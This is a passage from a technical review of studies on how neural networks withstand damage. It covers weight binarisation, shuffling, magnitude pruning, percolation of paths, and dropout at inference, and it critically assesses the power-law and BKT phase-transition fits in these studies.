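The group next tested how much of the arrangement of a layer's weights they could destroy without destroying accuracy. They shuffled the weights in seven ways, labelled A to G. The table below describes each shuffle in terms of the weight matrix, which has one row for each receiving neuron and one column for each input.

| Scheme | What the group shuffles | What stays the same | Every sign in place? |
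|---|---|---|---|
| A | All weights, across the whole table | The total numbers of positive and negative weights | No |
| B | Positive weights among positive positions, negative among negative | The numbers of positive and negative weights in every row and column | Yes |
| C | Weights within each column | The positive and negative totals of each column | No |
| D | Weights within each row | The positive and negative totals of each row | No |
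| E | Weights of the same sign within each column | The column totals, and the numbers in every row and column | Yes |
| F | Weights of the same sign within each row | The row totals, and the numbers in every row and column | Yes |
| G | Positions of positive weights, by repeated swaps | The numbers of positive and negative weights in every row and column | No |

Only schemes B, E and F kept accuracy high, and the other four reduced it to chance. Jankowski and colleagues say that for accuracy to stay high, every row and column must keep its numbers of positive and negative weights, and every weight must keep its sign. The second condition guarantees the first, but the first is not enough on its own, because scheme G meets it and still reduced accuracy to chance.

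Even the three successful schemes worked well only on the easy task. Before any pruning, they lowered the accuracy of both kinds of network, and the hard-task networks lost far more. As the group pruned more weights, the shuffled easy-task networks recovered steadily until they matched the unshuffled ones. The shuffled hard-task networks recovered abruptly, much as the binarised ones had.

Differences of scale between neurons cannot fully explain the damage from binarisation. Scheme F preserves each trained neuron's total positive and total negative weight, yet the performance of the hard-task networks still collapses and recovers. Performance therefore also depends on how the weight sizes are distributed among each neuron's connections.

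A comparison across digits supports the same conclusion. For every pair of digits, the group measured how much accuracy the networks lost to binarisation and to scheme B. The two losses ranked the pairs in almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Binarisation makes all sizes equal and scheme B moves them to the wrong connections, but both keep every sign. The rankings are probably similar because both methods destroy the link between a connection and its trained size.

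### Do signs matter more than sizes?

Jankowski and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of positive and negative connections matters more than the exact sizes of the weights. The most obvious objection comes from their own main result. Binarisation preserves every sign, but the hard-task networks still fall to about 50% accuracy, so the signs alone are not sufficient.

Signs seem to matter more than sizes in the shuffling experiments, because the networks stay accurate only when the signs stay in place. But none of the seven schemes shuffles the signs while keeping every size in place. We can predict what that would do to an idealised neuron with Gaussian weights centred on zero. Random signs on the original sizes give weights whose cosine with the original weights is zero on average. The original signs give a cosine of $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, with shuffled sizes and 0.80 with equal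 sizes. Wrong signs would therefore do more harm than wrong sizes in any such set of weights, trained or not. This supports the claim that signs matter more, but the reason has more to do with the effect of multiplying by −1 than with what networks learn.

The recovery under pruning is weaker support than it looks, because the positions of the surviving signs and the zeros still show which weights were large and which were small. At 80% sparsity, recording which weights survived takes about 0.72 bits per original weight if their positions have no pattern, while recording the survivors' signs takes 0.20 bits, so most of the description is about size. The same probably applies to the pruned and shuffled networks. The group's shuffling procedures leave zeros in place, which suggests that the networks were pruned first and only the surviving weights were shuffled.

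The noise and reversal experiments also count against a strong version of the claim, because binarised networks get better while some of their trained signs become wrong. The group warns against reading the gain from reversals as a sign that the weakest weights are critical. Overall, the evidence supports the narrower claim that a binarised hard-task network can do most of its task if it has the signs of its large weights and some way of ignoring the small ones.

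A network that uses only the signs of its weights can still perform well on a hard task if it is trained to do so. Courbariaux and colleagues trained a digit network that stored precise weights during training but computed its answers using only their signs, so training could correct for the resulting errors. The finished network had an error rate of 1.29% on all ten digits, against 1.30% for an ordinary network of the same design. It was far larger than those of Jankowski and colleagues, with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and it rescaled the sums of each neuron, which removes the problem of enlarged weights. Still, the result suggests that ordinary training leaves necessary information in the sizes of the weights because nothing discourages it from doing so.

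Training may not determine most of the signs. *Sign Lock-In* (Sakai and Ichikawa, 2026) tracked the signs of a language model's weights from the random start of training and found that most never changed permanently. The share that differed from their initial values rose early, then stayed well below 50%, the share expected if the final signs were unrelated to the initial ones. In three other trained models, including an image classifier, the singular values of the sign matrices had almost the same statistics as those of matrices filled by coin tosses. Signs seldom flip because a weight must pass through zero to change sign, and the small steps of training rarely bring a large weight back there.

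Training may leave a weight's random initial sign unchanged and adjust the magnitudes around it, so that flipping the sign later would harm the network even though the sign was not learned. So if a shuffle that moves the signs ruins a network, this does not prove that the signs hold what the network learned.

For the easy digit task, though, some of the learning must be in the signs. If we binarised one of these networks before training, it would have random signs and score about 50% on average. After training, the binarised network is accurate. Apart from the biases, the two binarised networks differ only in the weights that changed sign, so those changes must be enough to separate most 0s from 7s. Sign changes may be more common here than in a large language model, since Sakai and Ichikawa find that signs change more readily in small networks, at least when training uses small batches and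 a constant step size. Anyone who saved the starting weights could easily count the changes.

An older debate about signs concerns whether a pruned network can be retrained. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, reported that a pruned network given new starting weights could train successfully as long as the weights kept their original signs. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) found that signs were not sufficient in deeper networks, and that over the first 500 training steps, changes in size mattered substantially more than changes in sign. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) described work in which pruning followed by retraining failed because the procedure had lost the right signs. These results concern starting points for training, which only have to lead to a working network, so they don't show what a finished network needs.

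### The same damage in a language model

Jankowski and colleagues repeated most of these experiments on the language model DistilBERT, again damaging one layer at a time. Binarising an early layer of this model had done much more harm than binarising a late one. Noise (this time Gaussian) and sign reversals gave the same overall pattern of fragile early layers and robust late ones. The same-sign shuffle (scheme B) had almost no effect on the late layers.

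In the early layers, binarisation did substantially more damage than the same-sign shuffle, even though Gaussian weights would have a higher cosine similarity with the originals after binarisation (0.80) than after the shuffle (0.64). The most likely reason is that shuffling preserves the scale of the weights across the layer and binarisation does not.

The complete shuffle, scheme A, reduced the digit networks to chance, but DistilBERT still performed reasonably well after one of its pruned layers was shuffled this way. The group attributes this to residual connections, which the digit networks lack. A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output, so the original values reach the next block even if the layers in between produce nonsense.

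This makes robustness harder to interpret. A late layer may survive damage because its useful information is in its signs, because that information is spread over many weights, or because the model hardly needs the layer for this task. If the layer tolerates a shuffle that moves its signs, the first explanation is unlikely. Setting the whole layer to zero would be a useful comparison. If the F1 score barely changed, the layer's tolerance of binarisation would be little evidence of how it stores information.

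Residual connections do not obviously explain why early layers are more fragile, because the damaged layers in both the first and last blocks have them. The group suggests that later layers amplify early damage, and also cites an earlier study of a binarised BERT that also found shallow layers more sensitive to quantisation. The final classifier, by contrast, has no residual connection around it and no later layers to amplify its errors.

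Unlike with the other layers, the F1 score did not simply fall as the group reversed the signs of more weights in the layer that encodes each word's position. They believe the model is insensitive to reversing all signs at once because of its residual connections and its layer normalisation, which rescales the values for each word to a standard mean and spread. They argue that with every sign reversed, each of the six blocks undoes the previous reversal, and the original encoding returns at the end because six is even, though they did not test this.

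A weakness of this argument is that reversing the position layer does not reverse the word values that DistilBERT adds to it, so the sum is not reversed. There is also no obvious step in a block that would undo a reversal, because a residual connection keeps the sign of its input and layer normalisation turns a reversed input into a reversed output, apart from a constant.

A simpler possibility is that a complete reversal preserves the relations between positions. The model compares words by multiplying their values together, and the product of two position values stays the same when both change sign. A partial reversal distorts these products. After a complete reversal, the products of word values and position values would still have the wrong sign, so the recovery may not be complete. Testing a similar model with an odd number of blocks could distinguish the two explanations. When every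 sign is reversed, its score should recover if the explanation based on products is right, but not if the group's explanation is.

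## Pruning with retraining until the network fails

In a February 2026 preprint, Pesce and colleagues pruned their networks' smallest weights in 5,000 steps, removing an average of about 0.02% of the original connections per step. Unlike Jankowski and colleagues, they retrained the networks after every step.

The experiments used a fully connected network with four layers and a convolutional network with five. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, and neurons at different positions share the same weights, so pruning one weight removes it at every position. Both networks were trained on MNIST and KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters with the same image size and number of classes as MNIST.

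### The collapse near 1%

The networks could lose about 98% of their connections with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy collapsed when about 1% were left. On KMNIST, accuracy began to fall earlier and fell more gradually.

How abrupt the fall looks depends on the axis. On a linear sparsity axis from 0 to 100%, the points at 98% and 99% are so close that the curve between them looks like a cliff. But the network loses half of its remaining connections in that interval, the same proportion it loses in going from 0 to 50% sparsity. The fall would look less sudden on a logarithmic axis of remaining connections.

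Accuracy at chance level can again mean either guessing or one fixed answer. Pesce and colleagues also tracked two entropies, prediction entropy and outcome entropy, which can help to tell these apart. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log p_i .$$

The entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and $\log 10$, about 2.30, if all ten classes are equally likely. It can describe either the ten probabilities that a network gives for a single image or how often the network chooses each class across the whole test set. These two measures distinguish different kinds of failure, as three idealised networks illustrate.

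| Network | Accuracy | Entropy for a single image | Entropy of all its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, with 99% confidence | 100% | 0.08 | 2.30 |
| Guesses at random, with 99% confidence | 10% | 0.08 | 2.30 |
| Gives every image the same, nearly equal probabilities | 10% | 2.30 | 0 |

A network with no path left from the image to the answer must end up in the last row. Its output no longer depends on the image, so retraining can at best adjust the biases until the ten probabilities match the class frequencies. Uncertain predictions combined with identical answers would therefore be a sign of lost paths, while evenly spread wrong answers would show that some information from the image still gets through.

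The fourth measure, the evolution metric, tracks changes in the weights. At the collapse, it showed a burst of changes in the last layer, possibly because that layer is the easiest to retrain in a broken network. Training adjusts a weight according to its effect on the loss, and a weight in an early layer has no effect if every route from it to the output is gone. The surviving weights of the last layer still act directly on the scores. Retraining could therefore have been changing them at this late stage to compensate for damage elsewhere, but the burst could also mean that the last layer itself had become too sparse.

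### When the paths run out

Physicists study the loss of paths in percolation theory, which began with fluid seeping through a porous material. If we close channels at random, the fluid can still cross until too few are open to form a continuous route. Pruning weights corresponds to bond percolation, where channels are removed, and switching off neurons corresponds to site percolation, where the junctions between channels are removed.

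Suppose that every layer has $n$ neurons and that each connection between neighbouring layers survives with probability $1/n$. A neuron has $n$ possible inputs, so it keeps one on average. The number varies from neuron to neuron, however, and the chance of keeping none is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37 .$$

For $n=100$, this means 37 neurons in a layer have no input, 37 have exactly one and 26 have more. The counts are the same for outputs, so only about 40 of the 100 neurons have both an input and an output.

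An input is useful only if it comes from a neuron that the image can still reach. If $r_\ell$ is the fraction of reachable neurons in layer $\ell$ and each neuron keeps $c$ inputs on average, then in wide layers

$$r_{\ell+1} = 1-e^{-c\,r_\ell}.$$

Starting from an image in which every pixel counts as reached, the fractions are as follows.

| Average inputs per neuron | Reachable after 1 layer | After 4 layers | After 10 layers |
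|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 4% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 63% | 31% | 16% |
| 2 | 86% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As layers are added, the reachable fraction settles at a positive value if there is more than one input per neuron and shrinks towards zero otherwise. This transition is sharp only in a very deep network. After four layers, the fraction changes smoothly from 4% to 31% to 80%, so random loss of paths alone would produce a fairly gradual decline in a network as shallow as those of Pesce and colleagues.

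When a network keeps 1% of its connections, each neuron in a layer that receives 100 inputs keeps about one. In a layer that receives 1,000, each neuron keeps about ten, which is well above the dangerous level in the table. The first layer of a fully connected network for these images receives 784 pixels, so each of its neurons keeps about eight. In a convolutional network, the number depends on the size of the filters. A filter that covers 3 by 3 positions in 32 channels has 288 weights and would keep about three.

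The bottleneck is more likely to be near the output. Each neuron in the last hidden layer has only ten outgoing connections, one per class. If pruning thins all layers equally and keeps only 1% of the weights, 90% of these neurons have no outgoing connection. With 100 neurons in that layer, ten connections remain for ten classes, and each class has a 37% chance of receiving none. This would fit the burst of changes in the last layer. Pruning that ranks all weights together could leave the last layer denser and avoid the problem.

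Magnitude pruning with retraining is also far from random. Retraining can strengthen the routes that still work, which should keep a network working at densities where a random one would be broken. But some of the remaining connections may be useless. If a neuron loses all its outgoing connections, the gradient of the loss with respect to its incoming weights is zero. A few large incoming weights can therefore survive every round of pruning and count towards the 1%, although they lead nowhere.

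### Dropout and the limits of counting paths

*Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (Devlin and Sanders, 2025) analyses mathematically how dropout cuts paths through a network. Dropout is a training method that removes random neurons or connections at each step and restores them for the next. If it cuts every path, the network can learn nothing from the image in that step.

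The case of removed neurons is simple enough to work out by hand. Take $L$ hidden layers of $W$ neurons, with every neuron connected to all those in the next layer, and remove each neuron with probability $p$. A path exists as long as every layer keeps at least one neuron. A whole layer disappears with probability $p^W$, so the chance that a path remains is

$$\left(1-p^W\right)^L .$$

If each neuron is removed independently with probability $p=0.5$, a network with 32 layers of five neurons keeps a path from input to output about 36% of the time. With three layers of 64 neurons, half of the draws block every path only when $p$ reaches about 0.976, which leaves one or two neurons per layer on average. Devlin and Sanders proved that a threshold strictly between 0 and 1 exists if the width grows in proportion to the logarithm of the depth. A very deep network almost always keeps a path if the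 width grows faster than that, and almost always loses every path if it grows more slowly.

They also proved that dropout can nearly stop training in very deep, narrow networks without biases, and gave a heuristic argument for networks with biases. They do not claim that networks in practical use are narrow enough for this to matter. Their result only partly applies to pruning, because dropout is random and temporary, while magnitude pruning is selective and permanent.

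A trained network can also fail long before pruning has cut all its paths. In *Depth Fragility and Skeletal Universality*, Nguyen, Ha Pham and colleagues (2026) removed connections from three fully connected networks trained on Fashion-MNIST: a shallow one, a deep one and a wide one. Under random removal, the deep network's accuracy fell below half its original value when about 35% of its connections were gone, and the shallow network's did so at about 68%. Nearly all of the network was still connected when this happened. Under magnitude pruning, all three networks stayed near their original accuracy of about 89% until 85 to 95% of their connections were gone.

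They attribute the deep network's weakness to a signal that fades a little in every layer. If random removal leaves 65% of a layer's connections, a typical sum of same-sign contributions shrinks to 65% of its size, and after five such layers to 12%, while the biases stay the same. This is plausible, but three networks are too few to establish that vulnerability grows exponentially with depth. One clear example is enough to support the weaker conclusion that an intact set of paths does not guarantee a working network, and they have several.

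Lost paths therefore set a final limit that retraining cannot overcome. Whether the networks of Pesce and colleagues reached this limit depends on how the surviving 1% was distributed over the layers. Counting the neurons that still lay on a complete path at each of the 5,000 steps would show whether they did.

### The fitted power laws

Pesce and colleagues interpret the collapse as a second-order phase transition, in which the order parameter falls continuously to zero at a critical point, but with a singular slope there. Near such a point, physicists expect a power law:

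$$m \propto (d-d_c)^{\beta}.$$

Here $m$ is the order parameter, $d$ the fraction of connections left, $d_c$ its critical value and $\beta$ the critical exponent. For accuracy, $m$ would have to be the excess over chance level, since accuracy itself never falls to zero. Halving the distance between $d$ and $d_c$ halves $m$ if $\beta$ is 1, but reduces $m$ by only 29% if $\beta$ is 0.5, in which case most of the fall happens very close to $d_c$.

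They fitted such laws to their curves and found them consistent with a second-order transition, although in one case they could not determine an exponent. They suggest the behaviour is universal across architectures and datasets. That is a broad claim to base on two small networks and two datasets of the same format, particularly because the decline on KMNIST had a different shape.

Exponents of this kind are also very sensitive to the estimate of $d_c$. If measurements followed the law exactly, with $d_c$ at 1% and $\beta=0.5$, then $m$ would double between 1.1% and 1.4% of connections left, because the distance to the critical point grows fourfold. An experimenter who placed the critical point at 0.95% would calculate an exponent of 0.63 from the same two measurements, and one who placed it at 1.05% would get 0.36. Judging whether the fits establish a phase transition requires a comparison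 with the other experiments.

Power laws had appeared in pruning research before, with a different meaning. *Universality of Winning Tickets* (2021) fitted the error of image classifiers under repeated magnitude pruning and retraining, using a formula from earlier work by Rosenfeld and colleagues. The error starts at its unpruned value, levels off at a maximum when almost nothing is left, and in between approximately follows

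$$\epsilon \approx \epsilon^{\uparrow}\left(\frac{p}{d}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon^{\uparrow}$ is the maximum error, $d$ the density of remaining weights and $p$ a constant that sets where the power law begins and ends. With $\gamma=1$, each halving of the density doubles the error. The paper reads $\gamma$ as a critical exponent and compares it across models, because physical systems of the same class share their exponents. But this law measures density from zero, where Pesce and colleagues measure it from a critical value, and the fitted curve is smooth at every density above zero. A power law in pruning data is thus compatible with a steady decline that has no breaking point.

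### Which connections survive

Pesce and colleagues found that how well a network with 1 or 2% of its connections learns depends on how those connections are distributed among neurons, as well as how many there are. They compared the pruned network with two other kinds of sparse network. In the first, each neuron had the same number of connections as in the pruned network (its degree), but the connections led to different partners. In the second, the same total number of connections was placed at random. Only the first kind could be trained to a level similar to the pruned network's.

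The usual way to rewire a network without changing degrees is to swap partners. If A connects to C and B to D, the swap connects A to D and B to C instead, and all four neurons keep the same number of connections. Jankowski and colleagues used swaps on the positive weights in one of their shuffles, and accuracy fell to chance. The two findings are compatible because their networks were not retrained. Swapping destroys the function that training stored in particular connections, but the rewired network can still learn a new one if it is trained again.

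The degrees contain information about the task. MNIST digits lie mostly in the central 20 by 20 pixels of a 28 by 28 image, and the border is almost always black. About half of the connections placed at random in the first layer would start at border pixels and carry no signal. A pruned network has presumably lost most of those connections, and rewiring with fixed degrees does not bring them back. It also creates no new neurons with inputs but no outputs, whereas random placement at about one connection per neuron creates many.

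The random networks may therefore have failed simply because some connections went to border pixels and some neurons lacked inputs or outputs. A stricter control would place connections at random but avoid the border pixels and give every neuron at least one input and one output. If those networks trained well, the exact number of connections per neuron would matter little. *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* notes that why some sparse structures train better than others with the same sparsity is poorly understood, and proposes studying the patterns that pruning leaves in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

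### Networks that are sparse from the start

A network can also learn with 1% of its connections from the beginning, if training can change which connections those are. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* used three layers of 1,000 neurons at 99% sparsity, followed by a dense output layer. After each pass through the training images, training deleted a small fraction of the weakest connections and added an equal number of new ones, either at random or where a rule based on the existing connections predicted them. Both versions reached competitive accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and a dataset of handwritten letters.

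These networks work at a density of about 1%, where those of Pesce and colleagues collapsed, so networks do not generally fail at that density. Neurons in the first layer have about eight inputs on average, and those in the second and third layers have ten. The dense output layer also removes the bottleneck between the last hidden neurons and the ten classes.

The group then removed connections without retraining, in three different orders, and averaged the results over 32 networks.

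| Order of removal | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weakest first | Fell only slightly up to about 80% removed, then steeply |
| Random | Fell gradually and reached its minimum at about 80% removed |
| Strongest first | Reached its minimum after the loss of 1 to 10% |

Removing 80% of the sparse connections leaves about two inputs per neuron, or 0.2% of all possible connections. Weakest-first removal becomes destructive soon afterwards, roughly where paths begin to disappear according to the earlier calculation, and the two may be related. But random removal leaves the same number of connections at that point, and accuracy has already reached its minimum by then. Strongest-first removal ruins the network while each neuron still has about nine inputs. The network fails under random and strongest-first removal because the wrong connections are missing, when most of its neurons should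 still be reachable.

Networks tolerate weakest-first removal partly because of how they were trained. The last round of regrowth adds connections with random values centred on zero, which have little or no time to become useful and are among the first removed. Networks with random regrowth tolerated weakest-first removal better on all four datasets. The group attributes the difference to these networks' larger share of medium and fairly large weights, which remain when the small ones are gone.

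## Switching off neurons at random after training

In a March 2026 preprint, Pan and colleagues switched off whole neurons instead of deleting connections. During training, they used dropout, switching off each hidden neuron with probability $p_{\text{train}}$, which discourages neurons from relying on one particular neighbour. After training, they froze the weights and switched off each hidden neuron with probability $p_{\text{eval}}$ while the network classified the test images. They varied the two probabilities separately, so they could train a network with little damage and test it with a lot, or the other way round.

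The networks were fully connected, with two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons, and classified all ten MNIST digits. The group trained them on between 10,000 and 60,000 images. For each setting, it trained 20 networks and tested each with 100 random sets of neurons switched off, so every average covers 2,000 damaged networks. Percolation has almost no effect at moderate damage, because even with 60% of the neurons off, the chance that a layer of 50 loses all of them is below one in 100 billion.

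### Rescaling the neurons that remain

Whenever some neurons are off, Pan and colleagues multiply the activations of the others to make up for the loss:

$$\tilde h_i = \frac{m_i}{1-p}\,h_i .$$

Here $h_i$ is the normal activation of neuron $i$, and $m_i$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. With 60% of the neurons off, a neuron with an activation of 2 outputs 5 in 40% of draws and 0 in the rest, so its average output is still 2.

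Without rescaling, the sums in the next layer would shrink to 40% of their size on average, and shrink again in every later layer. Nguyen and colleagues attributed the weakness of their deep network to a similar fading signal. Rescaling prevents the fading but makes each neuron's output vary more. Its standard deviation is $h_i\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is a third of the normal activation with 10% of the neurons off, 1.2 times with 60% off and three times with 90% off.

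The damage therefore acts much like noise added to the activations, and this noise does not average out completely because of the ReLU. If a neuron's summed input is normally negative, noise sometimes lifts it above zero and the neuron activates, but noise in the other direction leaves the output at zero. As a result, average activations in later layers can drift upwards even though rescaling preserves the average of each damaged neuron.

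### Three regimes

The group described the effect of training data on the test loss $L$ with a power law,

$$L \propto N^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of training images. With an exponent $\alpha$ of −0.5, six times as many images would cut the loss to 41% of its value. With +0.5, they would multiply it by 2.4. Pan and colleagues sort the networks into three regimes by the sign of $\alpha$, with names modelled on medical terms.

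| The group's name | In plain words | Exponent | Effect of more training images on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eumentia | Working: the network has learned, and still works when damaged | Negative | Lowers it |
| Dementia | Failing: the network has learned, but damage after training ruins its answers | Positive | Raises it |
| Amentia | Untrainable: too many neurons were off during training for the network to learn | About zero | Almost none |

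*Dropout during inference as a model for neurological degeneration* (2018) made the comparison with dementia earlier, switching off neurons in an image-captioning network to imitate the language of Alzheimer's patients.

A network tested with 70% of its neurons off can be in any of the three regimes, depending on its training. It fails if 10% of the neurons were off during training, works if 20% were, and never learns if far more were. Training with a moderate share of neurons off thus prepares a network to work with more of them off later. *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training* (2020) found something similar with 80% of the neurons off during training. Random sub-networks performed well, even ones never used in training. The performance gap between sub-networks and the full network was larger for narrow networks and high dropout rates.

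An older experiment found that training dropout had less effect. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained MNIST networks with 10, 20 or 30% dropout and then silenced more and more neurons. Networks trained on correct labels were similarly robust at all three dropout rates. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the boundary of the failing regime moves from 60% to 77% of neurons off as training dropout rises from 10% to 30%. The two results can both be right because Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy on the training images, while the boundary in the newer experiment is the point where extra data begins to raise the test loss, which need not be where accuracy falls.

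### How more data can make a damaged network worse

In the failing regime, accuracy hardly changes as the training set grows, but the loss rises. The loss can rise without a fall in accuracy because it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. For example, a damaged network might be right 40% of the time, always giving its chosen digit a probability of 60% and dividing the rest equally among the other nine. Its loss would be 2.07. Another damaged network, trained on more images, might be right 45% of the time but give its chosen digit a probability of 99%. Its loss would be 3.75, compared with 2.30 for a network that gives every digit the same probability.

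Extra training could produce this difference by spreading the ten scores further apart. Doubling all the scores, for example, leaves every answer the same but makes the network more confident. That usually lowers the loss of an intact network, which is nearly always right. In a damaged network, it also doubles the errors in the scores, and wrong answers add much more to the loss. To check how much of the failing regime comes from overconfidence, we could divide each damaged network's scores by the constant that gives the lowest loss on a separate set of images. If more training data then lowered the loss again, overconfidence would be the main cause.

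Language models also become more fragile with more training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained small language models on 4 to 128 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then added noise to their weights. Without noise, the models improved with more data, but the same amount of noise harmed them more. As the training data increased, the error of the noisy models first fell and then rose. With stronger noise, the rise began with less data.

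If digit networks follow the same U-shaped curve, the exponent $\alpha$ is only the slope over the range of training-set sizes tested. A heavily damaged network would already be on the rising side at 10,000 images, while a lightly damaged one might still be on the falling side at 60,000. The boundary between working and failing would then move towards lighter damage as the training set grew, so 60% would not be a fixed critical point.

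Rounding weights, or quantisation, has a similar effect. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that quantisation harms language models more the longer they are trained, and that training on more data eventually makes the quantised model worse. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) disputes the cause. In the models it examined, the harm increased abruptly when the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, was lowered near the end of training, regardless of the amount of data. Pan and colleagues also lower the learning rate during training, so the same effect could occur in their networks. Lowering the rate is probably not the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero for every model in their controlled experiments and still found more harm in models trained on more data.

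### The scaling analysis, step by step

The group's evidence for a phase transition comes from comparing networks trained on different numbers of images. They trained the networks with 10% of the neurons off, then plotted the loss against $p_{\text{eval}}$, with one curve for each training set size. The networks trained on more images have lower loss when $p_{\text{eval}}$ is below about 60% and higher loss when it is above, so the curves cross near that value.

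The next step is to choose a rule for how the transition should narrow as the system grows. In a magnet, the rule follows from the correlation length, the distance over which the atoms influence one another. This length grows without limit near the critical point of an infinite magnet, but in a finite one it cannot exceed the magnet's size, and that limit rounds off the transition. In an ordinary second-order transition, the correlation length $\xi$ follows a power law,

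$$\xi \propto |p-p_c|^{-\nu},$$

and the width of the rounded region shrinks as $N^{-1/\nu}$ if $N$ stands for the size.

Pan and colleagues prefer a different rule, from the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition. This transition occurs in a two-dimensional model magnet whose atoms can point in any direction within a plane. Its correlation length grows much faster near the critical point:

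$$\xi \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{a}{|p-p_c|^{\sigma}}\right), \qquad \sigma=\tfrac12 .$$

The width then shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of the size. The group chose this rule by analogy with such a magnet. Below the magnet's critical temperature, the correlation between two atoms falls as a power of their distance, much as the loss in the working regime falls as a power of $N$. The group left $\sigma$ free because they had not derived the rule from how a network works. The analogy is weaker on the other side of the transition, where correlations in the magnet fall exponentially but the group still fitted a power law to the loss.

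The BKT rule gives the rescaled variable

$$x=(p_{\text{eval}}-p_c)\,[\log (N/N_0)]^{1/\sigma}.$$

The group set the constant $N_0$ to 1. If the rule is right, all the curves should coincide when the loss is plotted against $x$. The group tried different values of $p_c$ and $\sigma$, and the points came closest to a single curve with $p_c = 0.60 \pm 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.8 \pm 0.1$.

For a network with 10,000 images and 70% of the neurons off, $x$ is $0.10 \times 9.21^{1.25}$, or 1.60. For a network with 60,000 images, $x$ reaches the same value with 68% of the neurons off, so the fit implies that the two networks have the same loss. The difference of two percentage points is no larger than the stated uncertainty in $p_c$.

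### Two rules that fit equally well

The group repeated the analysis for networks trained with up to 50% of their neurons off and also tried the ordinary power law. The misfit in the table is the reduced chi-squared, which is the average squared distance of the points from the common curve, in units of their expected error.

| Off in training | Crossing point (BKT-like fit) | BKT-like fit, $\sigma$ | Misfit | Power-law fit, $\nu$ | Misfit |
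|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 26.6 | 8.1 ± 0.7 | 27.4 |
| 20% | 73% | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 115 | 11 ± 3 | 114 |
| 30% | 77% | 0.9 ± 0.3 | 184 | 9 ± 2 | 185 |
| 40% | 81% | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 106 | 10 ± 3 | 106 |
| 50% | 83% | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 188 | 8 ± 1 | 181 |

The average misfit in the table is 124 for the BKT-like rule and 123 for the power law, so neither has an advantage, although Pan and colleagues say the BKT-like rule fits better on average.

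The training sets are too similar in size to distinguish the two rules. They differ by a factor of six, but their logarithms differ by only 19%. The BKT-like rule with $\sigma=0.8$ and the power law with $\nu=8.1$ both stretch the curve for 60,000 images by 25% relative to the curve for 10,000. For training sets between these sizes, the two rules differ by about half a percent.

The group argues that the large values of $\nu$ support the BKT interpretation, because the BKT rule is the limit of a power law with infinite $\nu$. But over such a narrow range, the two exponents carry the same information. The rules stretch the curves equally when $\nu \approx \sigma \log N$. For a training set of about 25,000 images, $\log N$ is 10.1, and multiplying the five values of $\sigma$ by 10.1 gives 8, 11, 9, 10 and 8, which are the fitted values of $\nu$ to the nearest whole number.

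Experiments with smaller training sets could distinguish between the two rules. Between 600 and 60,000 images, the curve would stretch by 97% under the BKT-like rule and by 77% under the power law, if networks trained on so few images still followed either rule. Larger sets would also help, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. If the BKT-like rule holds, making the transition half as wide as it is at 60,000 images would take about 200 million images.

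The misfits are also too large for either rule to be exact. According to *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared* (Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior, 2010), a true model should give a reduced chi-squared near 1, with a typical spread of 0.045 for 1,000 data points. A value of 26.6 means the points miss the common curve by about five times their expected error, and a value of 188 means nearly fourteen times. Andrae and colleagues warn against using this measure for nonlinear models, because the number of independent data points left after fitting is unknown. But that number is at most the total number of points minus one, so correcting it would not noticeably lower these misfits.

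The curves may still look close together on a plot. Averaging over many networks makes the expected errors small, so even a slight mismatch produces a high misfit, and part of the mismatch may come from drawing straight lines between neighbouring points. But the group defined the uncertainties in $\sigma$ by how far $\sigma$ can move before the misfit rises 30% above its minimum. These are not ordinary statistical errors, and they are a poor guide to the true uncertainty if neither rule fits within the errors.

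The BKT transition is difficult to locate even in the model magnet where physicists understand it best. Hsieh, Kao and Sandvik (2013), in *Finite-size scaling method for the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless transition*, simulated square magnets from 16 to 512 atoms wide, a thousandfold range in the number of atoms. Small logarithmic corrections still shifted their estimate of the critical temperature by several times its error. *Finite-Size scaling analysis of many-body localization transition in quasi-periodic spin chains* (2021) compares BKT and power-law fits for a quantum system, and predicts that the apparent critical point of a BKT transition will keep drifting at sizes of around 1,000. Pan and colleagues, however, fit one fixed crossing point to all their training set sizes.

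### A gradual change with the same crossing

The crossing itself follows from the way the group defines the regimes. Where $\alpha$ is zero, the loss does not depend on the number of training images, so curves that follow the power law must all meet there. This requires only that $\alpha$ changes sign, and it can do so gradually. If $\alpha$ increases in proportion to the damage, with a slope $k$, then

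$$L = C\,N^{k(p-p_c)} = C\,e^{\,k(p-p_c)\log N}.$$

With $k=1$ and $p_c=0.6$, raising the number of images from 10,000 to 60,000 lowers the loss from $0.40C$ to $0.33C$ when half the neurons are off, but raises it from $2.5C$ to $3.0C$ when 70% are off. At any finite $N$, the loss changes smoothly through the crossing.

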